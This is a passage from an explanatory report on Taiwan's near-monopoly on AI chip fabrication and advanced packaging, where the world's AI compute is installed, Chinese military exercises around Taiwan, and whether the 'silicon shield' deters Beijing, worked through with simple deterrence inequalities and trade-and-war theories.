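# AI compute concentrated in Taiwan: its effects on cross-strait deterrence and on AI risk

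## What is the dispute over Taiwan, and what does deterring a war there mean?

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of about 23 million people on an island off China's southeastern coast. The government in Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory and has never ruled out taking it by force, a dispute much older than Taiwan's chip industry. Taiwan's factories, above all those of the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), now make nearly all the chips that train and run the most advanced AI models. Scholars and officials disagree over whether the world's dependence on these chips makes a war more or less likely, and the contest between the United States and China over AI has made that question more important.

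### Beijing's claim and Washington's ambiguity

The dispute dates from the Chinese Civil War, which Nationalists and Communists fought on and off between 1927 and 1949. The Nationalists lost and moved the government of the Republic of China to Taiwan, while the Communists founded the People's Republic on the mainland. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. The island elects its own president and parliament and has its own army and currency, though only about a dozen states formally recognise it. Since the split, Chinese leaders have vowed to take control of Taiwan, "whether through diplomatic or military means", in the words of ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

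Xi Jinping, China's president, restated Beijing's claim to Taiwan on 12 November 2026. Reuters' *China's Xi says Taiwan 'reunification' must happen as history cannot be stopped* (2026) reports that he called unification an unwavering historical mission of the Communist Party, said it should come peacefully, and offered talks on the basis of the one-China principle, which holds that there is one China and that Taiwan belongs to it. Taiwan's government rejects that principle. Chips hardly figure in the dispute. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* argues that Beijing's interest in unification exists apart from any economic benefit the island could bring.

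The United States is Taiwan's main backer but not its treaty ally. In 1979 Washington switched diplomatic recognition from Taipei to Beijing, and Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supply Taiwan with defensive arms but not to fight for it. American governments have since mostly declined to say whether they would intervene in a war, a policy called strategic ambiguity. Beijing therefore has to allow for American intervention, and Taipei cannot count on American help if it provokes a war by declaring independence. In polls of Taiwanese people over the past five years, about half expected the United States to send soldiers after a Chinese invasion and about half did not, according to ABC News' *Taiwan may take a backseat when Xi and Trump meet* (2026).

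Discussions of the risk often focus on 2027, the centenary of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, for which Xi has set a modernisation goal. According to *China in 2026* (2025), senior American officers believe he wants the PLA ready to invade Taiwan by then, "should the order be given". The goal is a deadline for capability and does not commit him to a war in 2027 or any other year. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) reads the US Defense Department's annual assessment the same way, as describing a "capability development deadline" on which China keeps making progress despite purges of its senior officers. If the PLA meets the goal, Beijing's restraint will depend more on its leaders' choices and less on the limits of its forces.

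### The forms an attack could take

Most people picture a war over Taiwan as an invasion, in which Chinese troops cross the strait and try to take the island and its government. Most of Taiwan's chip factories, or fabs, are on the western plain facing the mainland, so the fighting would surround them. The fabs could end up destroyed, idle or under Chinese control.

In a blockade, the Chinese navy and air force would stop ships and aircraft from reaching or leaving Taiwan. A blockade is an act of war under international law, but it could leave every fab intact. It would keep finished chips on the island and keep out the supplies the fabs use, including fuel, because Taiwan imports nearly all its energy.

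A quarantine would look milder than a blockade because China's coast guard, rather than its navy, would inspect or turn back some of the ships bound for Taiwan and describe this as customs or law enforcement. Beijing could let food through and hold up chips, or let chips through to keep foreign governments calm. Choosing which goods got through would give it leverage over Taiwan's customers. The United States would have to decide whether to use force against what China presented as police work.

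Missile strikes could accompany any of these or come alone. Chip factories need constant power, so a campaign against the electricity grid or the ports could stop production without hitting the factories.

Grey-zone pressure is coercion that stays below the threshold of armed conflict, such as daily flights near the island, coast guard incursions, sabotage, and cyberattacks. The fabs keep running under this pressure, but the online magazine Domino Theory suggests that AI-assisted hacking could degrade TSMC's production without the political consequences of open force. The constant military presence also shortens warning time. *Amid PLA pressure, Taiwan starts drill to simulate rapid deployment* (Chung, 2026) cites Taiwanese officials who said that sustained Chinese air and naval operations would leave the island's forces less time to respond in a crisis.

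### What China has rehearsed since 2022

China's current run of large exercises around Taiwan began in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taipei. Domino Theory describes the drills that followed her visit as China's largest around the island in decades. *Tracking China's Increased Military Activities in the Indo-Pacific in 2025* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), gives figures for most of the later exercises.

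| Exercise | Occasion | What the PLA practised |
|---|---|---|
| August 2022, unnamed | Pelosi's visit | Blockade; ballistic missiles fired over the island |
| Joint Sword, April 2023 | President Tsai Ing-wen's meeting with Pelosi's successor in California | Encirclement and precision strikes |
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | Inauguration of President Lai Ching-te | Control of sea and air, strikes on key targets; 46 naval vessels over two days |
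| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | Blockade of key ports; 153 aircraft sorties |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | Weeks after Lai called China a "foreign hostile force" | Sea and land strikes, including on a mock gas terminal; 135 sorties, 38 naval vessels |
| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | A record US arms sale | Blockade of the main ports, simulated missile strikes on military sites |

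PLA exercises have repeatedly targeted Taiwan's ports and energy supplies, both of which matter to chipmaking. In Justice Mission 2025, the PLA drew exercise zones around the ports of Keelung in the north and Kaohsiung in the south, reached well inside Taiwan's territorial waters, and disrupted 857 international flights. During Strait Thunder, PLA ground forces fired rockets at targets that resembled the liquefied natural gas terminal at Yongan, in Kaohsiung. The exercises have not escalated on every measure, though. Lin and colleagues point out that in December 2025 the PLA kept its aircraft carriers away and did not fire ballistic missiles over the island, which it had done in 2022.

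China gave the latest episode no name. Lee and Blanchard (2026), in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, quoted a senior Taiwanese security official as saying that China had massed more than 100 vessels in early November 2026, a larger naval deployment than in Justice Mission, and had simulated attacks on cities, including some in Taiwan. The official saw this as a rehearsal for a blockade and for wider operations in the western Pacific. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, another CSIS analysis, agrees that activity rose but attributes the rise to what were probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise.

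A single exercise across three regional commands would show that the PLA can already run a campaign on that scale, while overlapping operations would show only a high level of activity. The official spoke anonymously a week before a summit that Taipei was nervous about, so the more alarming reading calls for some caution. Either way, Taiwan's planners face much the same practical problem, because a fleet that assembles without an announcement is harder to distinguish from the start of a real blockade.

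Monthly counts of Chinese military flights around Taiwan also do not show steady escalation. Connell (2026), in *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*, from the Taiwan Security Monitor at George Mason University, counted 294 flights that month, the highest figure of 2026 but 27 percent below that of November 2025. The average for the first eleven months of 2026 was roughly 233 a month. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 319 a month from May 2024 to December 2025 in Taiwan's air defence identification zone alone, the outer airspace where Taiwan asks aircraft to identify themselves. Beijing also appears to vary the pressure for political reasons. Connell recorded 49 aircraft on 2 November, about four a day in the week of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit that China hosted, and none on 28 November, when Taiwan held local elections.

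### What it means to deter a war

To deter an attack is to convince the would-be attacker that it is better off not attacking. A rough inequality helps to separate the ways of doing this. Let V be the value Beijing places on controlling Taiwan, p the chance that an attack would succeed, C the cost of the war whatever its outcome, and W the value to Beijing of carrying on without one. An attack looks worthwhile only if

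pV − C > W.

Deterrence by denial lowers p by making the attack likely to fail. Taiwan's planned air defence network, the T-Dome, is an example, as are the Patriot missiles and radar that Taipei wants to buy for it. Deterrence by punishment raises C by threatening sanctions, lost trade or military retaliation that would hurt China even if it won. The "silicon shield", the claim that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island, is mostly an argument about punishment.

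People often forget W. If Beijing comes to believe that Taiwan is slipping away for good, or that its own position will only get worse, W falls, and a threat that was enough last year may not be enough now. So American assurances that Washington does not back Taiwanese independence are part of deterrence and do not simply weaken it. Nobody can put numbers on these terms, especially V, which for Xi is tied to national history and his own legacy. The inequality is mainly useful for asking which term a policy is meant to change.

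Extended deterrence is one state's effort to deter an attack on another. It is harder than self-defence because the protector has to persuade the attacker that it would accept casualties to defend someone else's territory. The United States does this for Japan and South Korea with treaties and tens of thousands of troops. Taiwan has had no such treaty since 1980 and hosts no American bases, so the American threat depends heavily on how Beijing judges American interests and whoever is president.

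Deterring a war over Taiwan means influencing three governments. Beijing must believe that an attack would fail or that its losses would outweigh the gains. Washington must remain willing to act, or at least look willing. Taipei must think its own defence worth paying for, and must avoid steps that Beijing would treat as grounds for war, especially a formal declaration of independence. A measure that helps with one government can do harm with another. When the Trump administration approved $11.1 billion of arms for Taiwan in December 2025, it strengthened Taiwan's defences and its confidence in American support, but China responded with the Justice Mission exercise.

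### After three summits

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, and arms sales were a main topic in what they said about Taiwan. At the May summit in Beijing, Xi warned that mishandling the issue could bring the United States and China into conflict. Afterwards Trump said he was holding back a further arms package worth about $14 billion and called it a "very good negotiating chip", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* (2026). The remark alarmed Taipei, partly because the Reagan administration had told it in 1982 that Washington had not agreed to consult Beijing on arms sales to Taiwan.

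In Washington in September, Xi asked Trump to say that the United States "opposes" Taiwanese independence. For decades American officials have said only that it "does not support" independence. *Xi Jinping pushes Trump to 'oppose' Taiwan independence in rare call* (Gan and Jiang, 2026) describes this as Xi's first public request of the kind. It quotes Jennifer Welch, a former White House official, who expects that China would use the new wording to undermine Taiwan's confidence in American support. The White House left Taiwan out of its fact sheet on the visit, as Focus Taiwan's *White House fact sheet omits Taiwan in Xi-Trump talks* (2026) reported, and the US ambassador to China said that policy had not changed.

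The third meeting took place in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the APEC summit. Xi told Trump to "do the right thing" on Taiwan, and Trump replied that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and would have had good reason to publish the stronger verb if Trump had used it, so its account is fairly good evidence that he kept to the old formula.

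By late October, a US official thought it much more likely that Washington would split the $14 billion arms package into smaller pieces, according to eNCA's *What's holding up Washington's $14bn arms sale to Taiwan?* (2026), and Connell found no new sale notified in November. Some of the delay in American deliveries has little to do with Xi. Taiwan is waiting for almost $30 billion of weapons from earlier orders, and Kuo Yu-jen, a Taiwanese defence specialist, told the ABC News report that manufacturers cannot produce enough missiles while the United States is using the same types in its war with Iran. This backlog delays deterrence by denial but is weak evidence about American intentions. Trump's description of the newest package as a bargaining chip is harder to dismiss, since it invites Beijing to ask what he would accept in exchange.

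After the two presidents met in Shenzhen, analysts consulted for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) called the détente fragile, citing new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal. The presidents plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

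## How much of the world's AI compute is made in Taiwan, and how much runs there?

Taiwan makes nearly all of the world's AI chips but runs very few of them. A chip that Nvidia designs in California may be made at a TSMC factory in Tainan, built into a server in Texas and run in Tennessee. Taiwan's share differs greatly from stage to stage.

### From a design to a working server

Nvidia, Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, Google with help from the American firm Broadcom, but none of them owns a factory that could make one. Taiwan has only a small part in designing AI chips. Its design companies, such as MediaTek, held 18.7 percent of the world market in 2025, well behind the American ones, and they mostly design chips for phones, screens and home electronics. Tung (2026), in *Taiwan at the Core*, takes that figure from the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI), a government-backed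 laboratory in Taiwan. Tung Chen-Yuan is Taiwan's representative in Singapore and wrote the book partly to promote the island's industry, but most of its numbers come from ITRI and TrendForce, a market research firm.

The designer sends the design to TSMC, which prints it layer by layer onto discs of silicon called wafers. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. ITRI put Taiwan's share of the world's foundry market, the business of making chips that other companies design, at 78.6 percent for 2025. That figure understates Taiwan's share of AI chip production because it includes simple chips for cars and appliances, which many countries can make. AI companies want the most advanced processes, where TSMC has had little competition. In late 2025 TSMC had more than 90 percent of its capacity in Taiwan, and an even larger share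 of its advanced capacity.

Some forecasts of Taiwan's share look much lower, but they are a poor guide to where AI chips come from now. TrendForce expects Taiwan to hold about 56 percent of the world's advanced capacity in 2030, down from 68 percent in 2021, and ITRI expects 61 percent in 2029. TrendForce counts every chip generation from 16 nanometers onward, and both totals include the factories of Intel and Samsung, which make few chips for AI data centers.

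China makes little of the world's AI compute. Huawei, its main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, according to estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. No public count breaks down AI chips by factory, but these figures are consistent with Taiwan making roughly nine-tenths or more of the total.

The main exception is Arizona, where TSMC has made 4-nanometer chips in volume since late 2024, including for Nvidia. (Nanometer figures name generations of the manufacturing process, and smaller numbers are newer.) But according to Tung, designers are moving their AI chips from 4 nanometers to 3 between late 2025 and 2026, and TSMC does not plan to mass-produce 3-nanometer chips in Arizona until the second half of 2027. Until then, TSMC's newest AI chips will come from Taiwan even as its American output grows.

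A processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung dominate this step, and the American firm Micron also competes. No Taiwanese company sells HBM under its own name, but Micron treats Taiwan as a core base for HBM production and in January 2026 agreed to pay $1.8 billion for another factory there. TSMC also makes the logic chips at the base of HBM stacks.

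The processor and memory then have to be joined into one unit. TSMC's CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate) method places them side by side on a thin layer with much finer wiring than a circuit board, then mounts that layer on a base. Ordinary packaging mostly protects a chip and connects it to a board, and many countries do it. Taiwan's share of all packaging and testing fell from at least 55 percent in 2021 to 48.1 percent in 2025.

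Advanced packaging has hardly spread beyond Taiwan. In December 2025 all seven of TSMC's advanced packaging plants were there. Nvidia has secured roughly 60 percent of their capacity, according to Domino Theory's *Advanced Packaging Is the Latest AI Bottleneck*, which leaves Google, AMD and Microsoft competing for much of the rest.

TSMC has had no advanced packaging plant in the United States, so it has shipped wafers made in Arizona to Taiwan for assembly and testing, as TrendForce (2025) reported in December 2025, citing the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. If construction went smoothly, TSMC could begin installing equipment at its American packaging plant by the end of 2027. In June 2026, by Tung's account, it was still applying for permits. TSMC lists two packaging plants among its current plans for Arizona.

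Chips made in Arizona almost certainly still make a round trip to Taiwan for packaging in late 2026, at least when TSMC packages them itself. Other firms could shorten the trip. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia widened its cooperation with a group of suppliers that includes TSMC, the American packaging firm Amkor and its Taiwanese rival SPIL, according to DIGITIMES's *深化與NVIDIA合作 鴻海下一代GPU、網路平台同步卡位* (2026). But new packaging plants take years to build, and for now most chips from Arizona must still go through a factory in Taiwan before use.

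Server assembly is the last step before installation. Three Taiwanese companies, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, build most of the world's AI servers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan exports leapfrog China*, and their shipments helped push American imports from Taiwan above those from China by late 2025. Taiwan's own share of assembly is smaller, because these companies also build abroad. Wistron opened a $700 million factory in Fort Worth, Texas, in July 2026, and it was already in mass production, according to *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips* (Stanciuc, 2026). More than ten Foxconn plants are working on Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026). Of the steps that Taiwanese companies lead, assembly looks the easiest to move.

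Fabrication is much harder to move, and it also limits growth. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reported that company leaders planning ahead consistently name chip manufacturing capacity as the limit on new compute (CNAS 2026). It quoted a Broadcom executive as saying that TSMC was hitting the limits of its capacity. Customers cannot easily switch manufacturers, because they commit most chip designs to a particular manufacturer's process one to three years ahead. A shortage at TSMC therefore affects nearly everyone who builds frontier AI.

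### Where the chips end up

Most AI chips made in Taiwan go to the United States. In May 2025, the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters, which are large groups of chips wired to work together, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The European Union had less than 5 percent. South Korea, which supplies much of the memory used with AI chips, had no publicly known large site in operation.

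Counts of AI clusters depend on what owners disclose. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which sorted clusters by country, covered only an estimated 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using similar data from Epoch AI, warned that the Chinese figures are lower bounds because little is known about China's computing infrastructure.

Epoch AI has since tried a method that does not need the owners' cooperation. Its database of AI chip imports, updated on 12 November 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. From these, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Lists of clusters miss secret sites, and customs records miss smuggled goods. Because the two methods have such different gaps,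 their agreement on an American share of nearly three-quarters is good evidence for it.

The Chinese share is less certain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Every other country, Taiwan included, shares the remaining 18 percent or so. Ownership is distributed differently from location. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but they also run data centers abroad. Any chips Google installs in Taiwan would be American-owned, but a missile could destroy them as easily as a Taiwanese company's.

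### Data centers in Taiwan

The best-documented AI data centers in Taiwan belong to Foxconn, which also assembles many AI servers. In May 2025 its chairman, Young Liu, announced a center with Nvidia that would eventually draw 100 megawatts, with a site in the southern city of Kaohsiung. Electricity was the constraint from the start. Liu called power "a very critical resource in Taiwan", though he avoided the word "shortage", and said Foxconn would begin with 20 megawatts and then add 40 (The Express Tribune, 2025).

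Foxconn later gave a firmer plan for a 27-megawatt, $1.4 billion center, which would be Taiwan's largest cluster of advanced AI chips. The Standard's *Foxconn, Nvidia US$1.4 billion Taiwan supercomputing cluster to be ready* reported a target date in the first half of 2026, but Foxconn does not appear to have announced that the center has opened. A 5-megawatt cluster run by Foxconn's subsidiary Visionbay.ai did open in July 2026. Customers were already using more than 90 percent of it, according to Focus Taiwan's *Hon Hai subsidiary begins commercial operations of 5MW AI cluster* (2026), which uses Foxconn's Taiwanese name, Hon Hai. CNA's *鴻海亞灣超算啟用 全台最大輝達HGX B300 AI集群營運* (2026) called it the island's largest cluster of Nvidia HGX B300 servers.

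American sites are far larger than Taiwan's. The largest in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the site's computing equipment at 946 megawatts in September 2026. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had more than 200 megawatts running by December 2025.

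| Site or plan | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Visionbay.ai cluster, Taiwan | 5 MW | Running since July 2026 |
| Foxconn and Nvidia center, Taiwan | 27 MW | Due in the first half of 2026, opening unconfirmed |
| Foxconn's full target, Taiwan | 100 MW | To be reached in steps, as power allows |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas | Over 200 MW | Running by December 2025 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | Running, September 2026 |

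Colossus 2 is nearly 190 times the size of the Visionbay.ai cluster and about 35 times the size of the center that Foxconn hoped to finish this year. The table leaves out a state computing center in Tainan, which mainly serves researchers and local companies, and the data centers of foreign cloud companies, which don't publish how many AI chips they have on the island. Taiwan's total capacity is therefore higher than Foxconn's alone, but it would have to be many times higher to matter on a world scale.

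### Why Taiwan hosts so little

Northern Taiwan, where much of the population and industry is, does not have enough spare electricity for large data centers. In 2024, the state-run utility, Taiwan Power Company (Taipower), stopped approving data centers larger than 5 megawatts north of Taoyuan, an area that includes Taipei. Data Center Dynamics' *Taiwan to stop large data centers in the north, cites insufficient power* noted that the last approvals there dated from September 2023. The halt was still in force in December 2025, when Taipower (2025) explained at a seminar that demand on the northern grid was growing quickly and that local disagreements often delayed new power infrastructure. A data center can use as much power as a chip factory on a far smaller plot, so a developer can put one in the middle of a city whose grid was not designed to supply it.

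Taipower wants large data centers built in central and southern Taiwan, closer to the power plants. Since November 2025 the government has also reviewed the energy use of any new or expanded data center of 5 megawatts or more. Large sites in the center and south must still wait about two years for Taipower to build the dedicated high-voltage lines they need, according to Liu (2026), in *AI data center boom in Taiwan faces power, high-voltage line hurdles*.

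Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled a 100-megawatt data center in the United States and found that a one-year delay would cost about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than a doubling of electricity prices would cost. They did not model Taiwan, but a company that can choose between countries has the same reason to avoid a slow grid there.

Norman Tsai, who chairs the Taiwanese renewable energy company INA Energy, told a Taipei forum in August 2026 that AI data centers are reluctant to come to Taiwan because it "lacks sources of electricity". Tsai sells the kind of power he says is missing, so he has a commercial interest in making this claim. Focus Taiwan's *Lack of low-carbon power could deter AI data center investment* (2026) reported his estimate that a developer can finish a data center in 12 to 24 months, while new transmission lines or substations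 often take five to ten years. His timings are less favorable to Taiwan than Taipower's.

Chip factories compete with AI data centers for electricity. TrendForce reports that Taipower's internal assessment projects the semiconductor industry will use about 52 billion kilowatt-hours in 2026 and 110 billion in 2035, which is an average of about 6 gigawatts rising to 12.5. The economics ministry counts only about 1.1 to 1.2 gigawatts of applications for AI data centers through 2035, so the increase in demand from chipmaking would be more than five times as large.

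The ministry also says the power system has room for another 2 to 3 gigawatts of applications. This seems to conflict with the halt in the north, but both could be true if the spare capacity is in the south or if the ministry is counting power plants not yet built. Taipower expects total demand to rise by more than 5 gigawatts by 2030. Even if developers built everything they have applied for, Taiwan's data center capacity in 2035 would be only a little more than Colossus 2 draws today.

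### Installed stock and new supply

Losing Taiwan's factories would stop most new supply of AI chips, but chips already installed elsewhere, such as in Tennessee or Texas, would keep running. Losing the data centers in Taiwan would immediately destroy part of the installed stock and the work customers were doing on it, though TSMC could replace the chips if its factories survived.

Losing the AI compute that runs in Taiwan would currently reduce the world's total only slightly. Installed AI compute worldwide exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Foxconn's 5 megawatts are about 0.05% of that power, and its 27-megawatt center would add less than 0.3%.

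A halt in new supply would be far more serious, because the stock is growing quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, more than an eighth of the compute the whole world had in January. Across all makers, the compute sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

A rough calculation shows what that rate implies. Doubling every three quarters means that sales grow by a factor of g = 2^(1/3), or about 1.26, each quarter. If growth has been steady, the share of all the compute ever sold that buyers received in the last four quarters is

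1 − g^(−4) = 1 − 2^(−4/3) ≈ 0.60.

If the world's AI compute grows about 2.5 times a year, about three-fifths of it is less than a year old. If sales stopped today and no chips wore out, the stock would be the same size a year from now, and AI companies would have roughly 40 percent of the compute they had expected. In practice, the shortfall would grow more slowly at first, because packaged chips and finished servers already outside Taiwan would still reach their buyers.

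## Does dependence on Taiwan's chips deter Beijing?

A war that stopped Taiwan's chip factories would leave Chinese companies short of chips along with everyone else, and Taiwanese leaders and many foreign analysts think this prospect makes Beijing less willing to attack. Domino Theory distinguishes two claims within this "silicon shield" argument. The first is that China holds back because it needs Taiwan's chips itself, and the second is that it holds back because the United States and other customers might fight to protect their own supply. Either claim could be true without the other. If China made all its own chips, for example, it might still fear the American navy.

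The claim that China's own reliance on Taiwan's chips deters Beijing does not depend on predicting what an American president would do. But Taiwanese specialists doubt it more than the claim about an American response, and most of those Domino Theory interviewed in 2024 considered it outdated.

### How the idea changed

The journalist Craig Addison (2000) introduced the idea in *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, published in the International Herald Tribune. He was thinking mainly of computers. Taiwan was then the third-largest maker of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan, and he listed the computer makers Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC as companies whose loss would hurt IBM, Dell and Cisco. Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese technology researcher, said on *'Silicon Shield'*, a podcast from the United States Institute of Peace, that Addison's later book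 described a "Republic of Computers" whose strength was its market share rather than its technological lead.

Most of Addison's case was about the United States. He compared Taiwan's electronics with Kuwait's oil, which he thought was the real reason the United States fought in 1991, and judged American action to defend the island "highly probable". In a longer version for the Taipei Times (May 2001), he called American intervention "certain" and added that the global economic consequences of an attack constrained China.

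Addison's evidence about Beijing mostly concerned Jiang Zemin, China's president at the time. Jiang had trained as an engineer and served as minister of electronics, and his son had a stake in a chip factory in Shanghai. Addison doubted that Chinese officers understood how much of the world's electronics depended on Taiwan, but he was confident that Jiang did. His argument therefore relied on China having a leader like Jiang, because the harm from a war restrains only leaders who know about it and believe it would happen.

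The claim about China's own supply became central later. By 2009 Taiwanese companies had moved much of their laptop and phone production to the mainland. Addison (2022), in *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield*, recalled that his documentary of that year therefore argued that China would not attack because it would harm itself, much as mutually assured destruction restrained both sides in the Cold War. When he re-released the film in 2022, a reviewer in the Taipei Times (2022) complained that it contained no view from Beijing, not even from state media. Most later writing on the shield has the same weakness, because Western and Taiwanese authors use trade statistics to infer what Chinese leaders fear and have very little evidence from the leaders themselves.

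By the 2020s the shield meant TSMC. President Tsai Ing-wen popularised the term in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *Taiwan and the Fight for Democracy* (2021), which described the chip industry as a shield that let Taiwan "protect itself and others" from authoritarian attempts to disrupt supply chains. Parts of her government were less comfortable with the phrase. The *Taipei Times* (2022) reported that one ministry preferred to say that Taiwan "has an important position in the global supply chain".

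Her successor, Lai Ching-te, has tied the argument to AI. In October 2026 he said that the world would rely increasingly on Taiwan's chips as demand for AI grew, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities* (2026). A month earlier his government had used a major trade show to present Taiwan as a democratic and reliable supplier, as AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles* (2026) described. After TSMC pledged another $100 billion to the United States in July, the cabinet promised to keep the company's most advanced technology at home, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan* (2026). Lai's government aims these messages mostly at customers and partners abroad, and it seems to count more on foreign support than on Beijing's fears for China's own factories.

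### What China would lose

China's dependence on Taiwan's chips is the share of its chips that come from the island, which Domino Theory puts at about 36 percent of imports. Two sources that see dependence as a deterrent instead cite China's share of Taiwan's chip exports, which shows how much Taiwan's chipmakers depend on Chinese customers. The Swedish think tank ISDP (2025) puts that share at 53.8 percent in 2023 and infers that it may make Beijing reluctant to invade. Vision of Humanity, which puts it at more than half, also counts it as a force for stability.

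Losing a third of its imported chips would still hurt China severely. Many of these are ordinary chips that Chinese factories build into phones, laptops and appliances, often for export, so the damage would spread to jobs and foreign earnings. Chinese leaders have reason to care about both, since the Communist Party bases its claim to rule partly on decades of rising incomes.

Huawei's output cannot replace Taiwan-made AI chips, but American export controls have kept China's legal supply of those chips small since 2022 and left Chinese companies partly reliant on smuggled ones. A war would cut China off from chips that it already struggles to get, while the United States would lose most of the supply for its much larger AI industry. The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0*, a 2024 defence of the shield, concedes that a disruption would probably hurt the United States and its allies more than China.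 If Beijing cares mostly about its position relative to Washington, this difference makes dependence on Taiwan's chips a weaker deterrent, and the AI race could weaken it further.

China is also trying to depend less on Taiwan's chips, though it fell far short of its target of making 70 percent of its own chips by 2025. Kuanchu Chou, a researcher at National Chengchi University in Taipei, told Domino Theory that China wants self-sufficiency more than it wants the most advanced technology. If he is right, Beijing has already accepted slower and more expensive chips in exchange for self-sufficiency, and the threat of losing better ones deters it less than the trade figures would lead one to expect.

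### Why trade might prevent a war, or cause one

Since ancient Greece, scholars have debated whether trade prevents war, according to *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, from IGCC, a University of California research institute. The most familiar argument that it does is about opportunity cost. A state that attacks a neighbour it trades with, or trades through, gives up that trade, so the more it trades, the more it loses by going to war.

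In the inequality for deterrence, pV − C > W, trade belongs in W, the value to Beijing of carrying on without a war. Let T be the value to China of the trade that a war would cut off, and W₀ the value of everything else about peace. The condition for an attack to look worthwhile becomes

pV − C > W₀ + T.

A larger T makes an attack less attractive. On this simple view, the shield is as strong as China's trade in chips is valuable.

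The political scientist Stephen Brooks concluded that globalised production should make states less interested in conquering territory. An invader could once take farmland, mines or oil wells and put them to use. When companies spread production across many countries, an invader captures only one piece of it, which may be worth little without the rest.

Dale Copeland, another American political scientist, argued that dependence on trade restrains a state while its leaders expect the trade to continue. If they expect to lose it, dependence can push them towards war, because they may choose to fight for the goods now rather than decline without them. The usual example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States. Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and by the following spring Japanese forces had seized the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies.

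Both ideas fit into the same inequality. Let q be the chance, as Beijing sees it, that China would keep its access in peacetime, and let g be the fraction of the lost trade's value that a successful conquest would recover. An attack is then worthwhile only if

p(V + gT) − C > W₀ + qT,

which rearranges to

pV − C + (pg − q)T > W₀.

The term (pg − q)T is the whole effect of dependence, which restrains an attacker when q is larger than pg and encourages one when q is smaller. This simplifies two books, but it shows where they differ. Brooks argues that g is small when production crosses many borders, while Copeland argues that q can fall.

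| Case | Expected access in peace (q) | Recoverable by conquest (g) | Effect of dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan's oil, 1941 | Near zero after the embargo | High | Encouraged war |
| China's ordinary chips, 2026 | Fairly high | Low | Restrains |
| China's advanced AI chips, 2026 | Low and changeable | Low | Little either way |

The entries are rough judgements, and the value of g for Taiwan depends on whether anyone could run the factories after capturing them. The last row matters most for AI. The United States already withholds the best AI chips from China, so Beijing has already suffered part of the loss that war would cause. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2022), published two months after the first broad American export controls, warned that a complete cutoff could leave China "with nothing to lose by invading". That goes too far for chips as a whole, because China still buys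 huge quantities of ordinary ones from Taiwan, but it is closer to the truth for AI compute.

But Copeland's theory does not imply that a cutoff would make China attack. Japan could pump the oil it captured, whereas China might be unable to make advanced chips in a captured TSMC factory. If so, a cutoff would remove a restraint on China without giving it much more economic reason to fight.

### What Scholten and Pham found in past crises

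IGCC notes that most research on trade and war relies on total imports and exports of finished goods. That makes it a poor guide to the chip industry, whose parts and machines cross many borders. According to the American Academy in Berlin, Etel Solingen argues that global value chains, in which companies in different countries each handle a step of production, bind states more tightly than older kinds of trade. Solingen adds that protectionism and trade wars now threaten those ties.

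In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (Review of International Political Economy), Scholten and Pham (2026) tested a related hypothesis, that trade in value chains deters escalation far better than other trade because a conqueror cannot take over the foreign inputs on which strategic goods depend. They examined all international crises to see which ones escalated.

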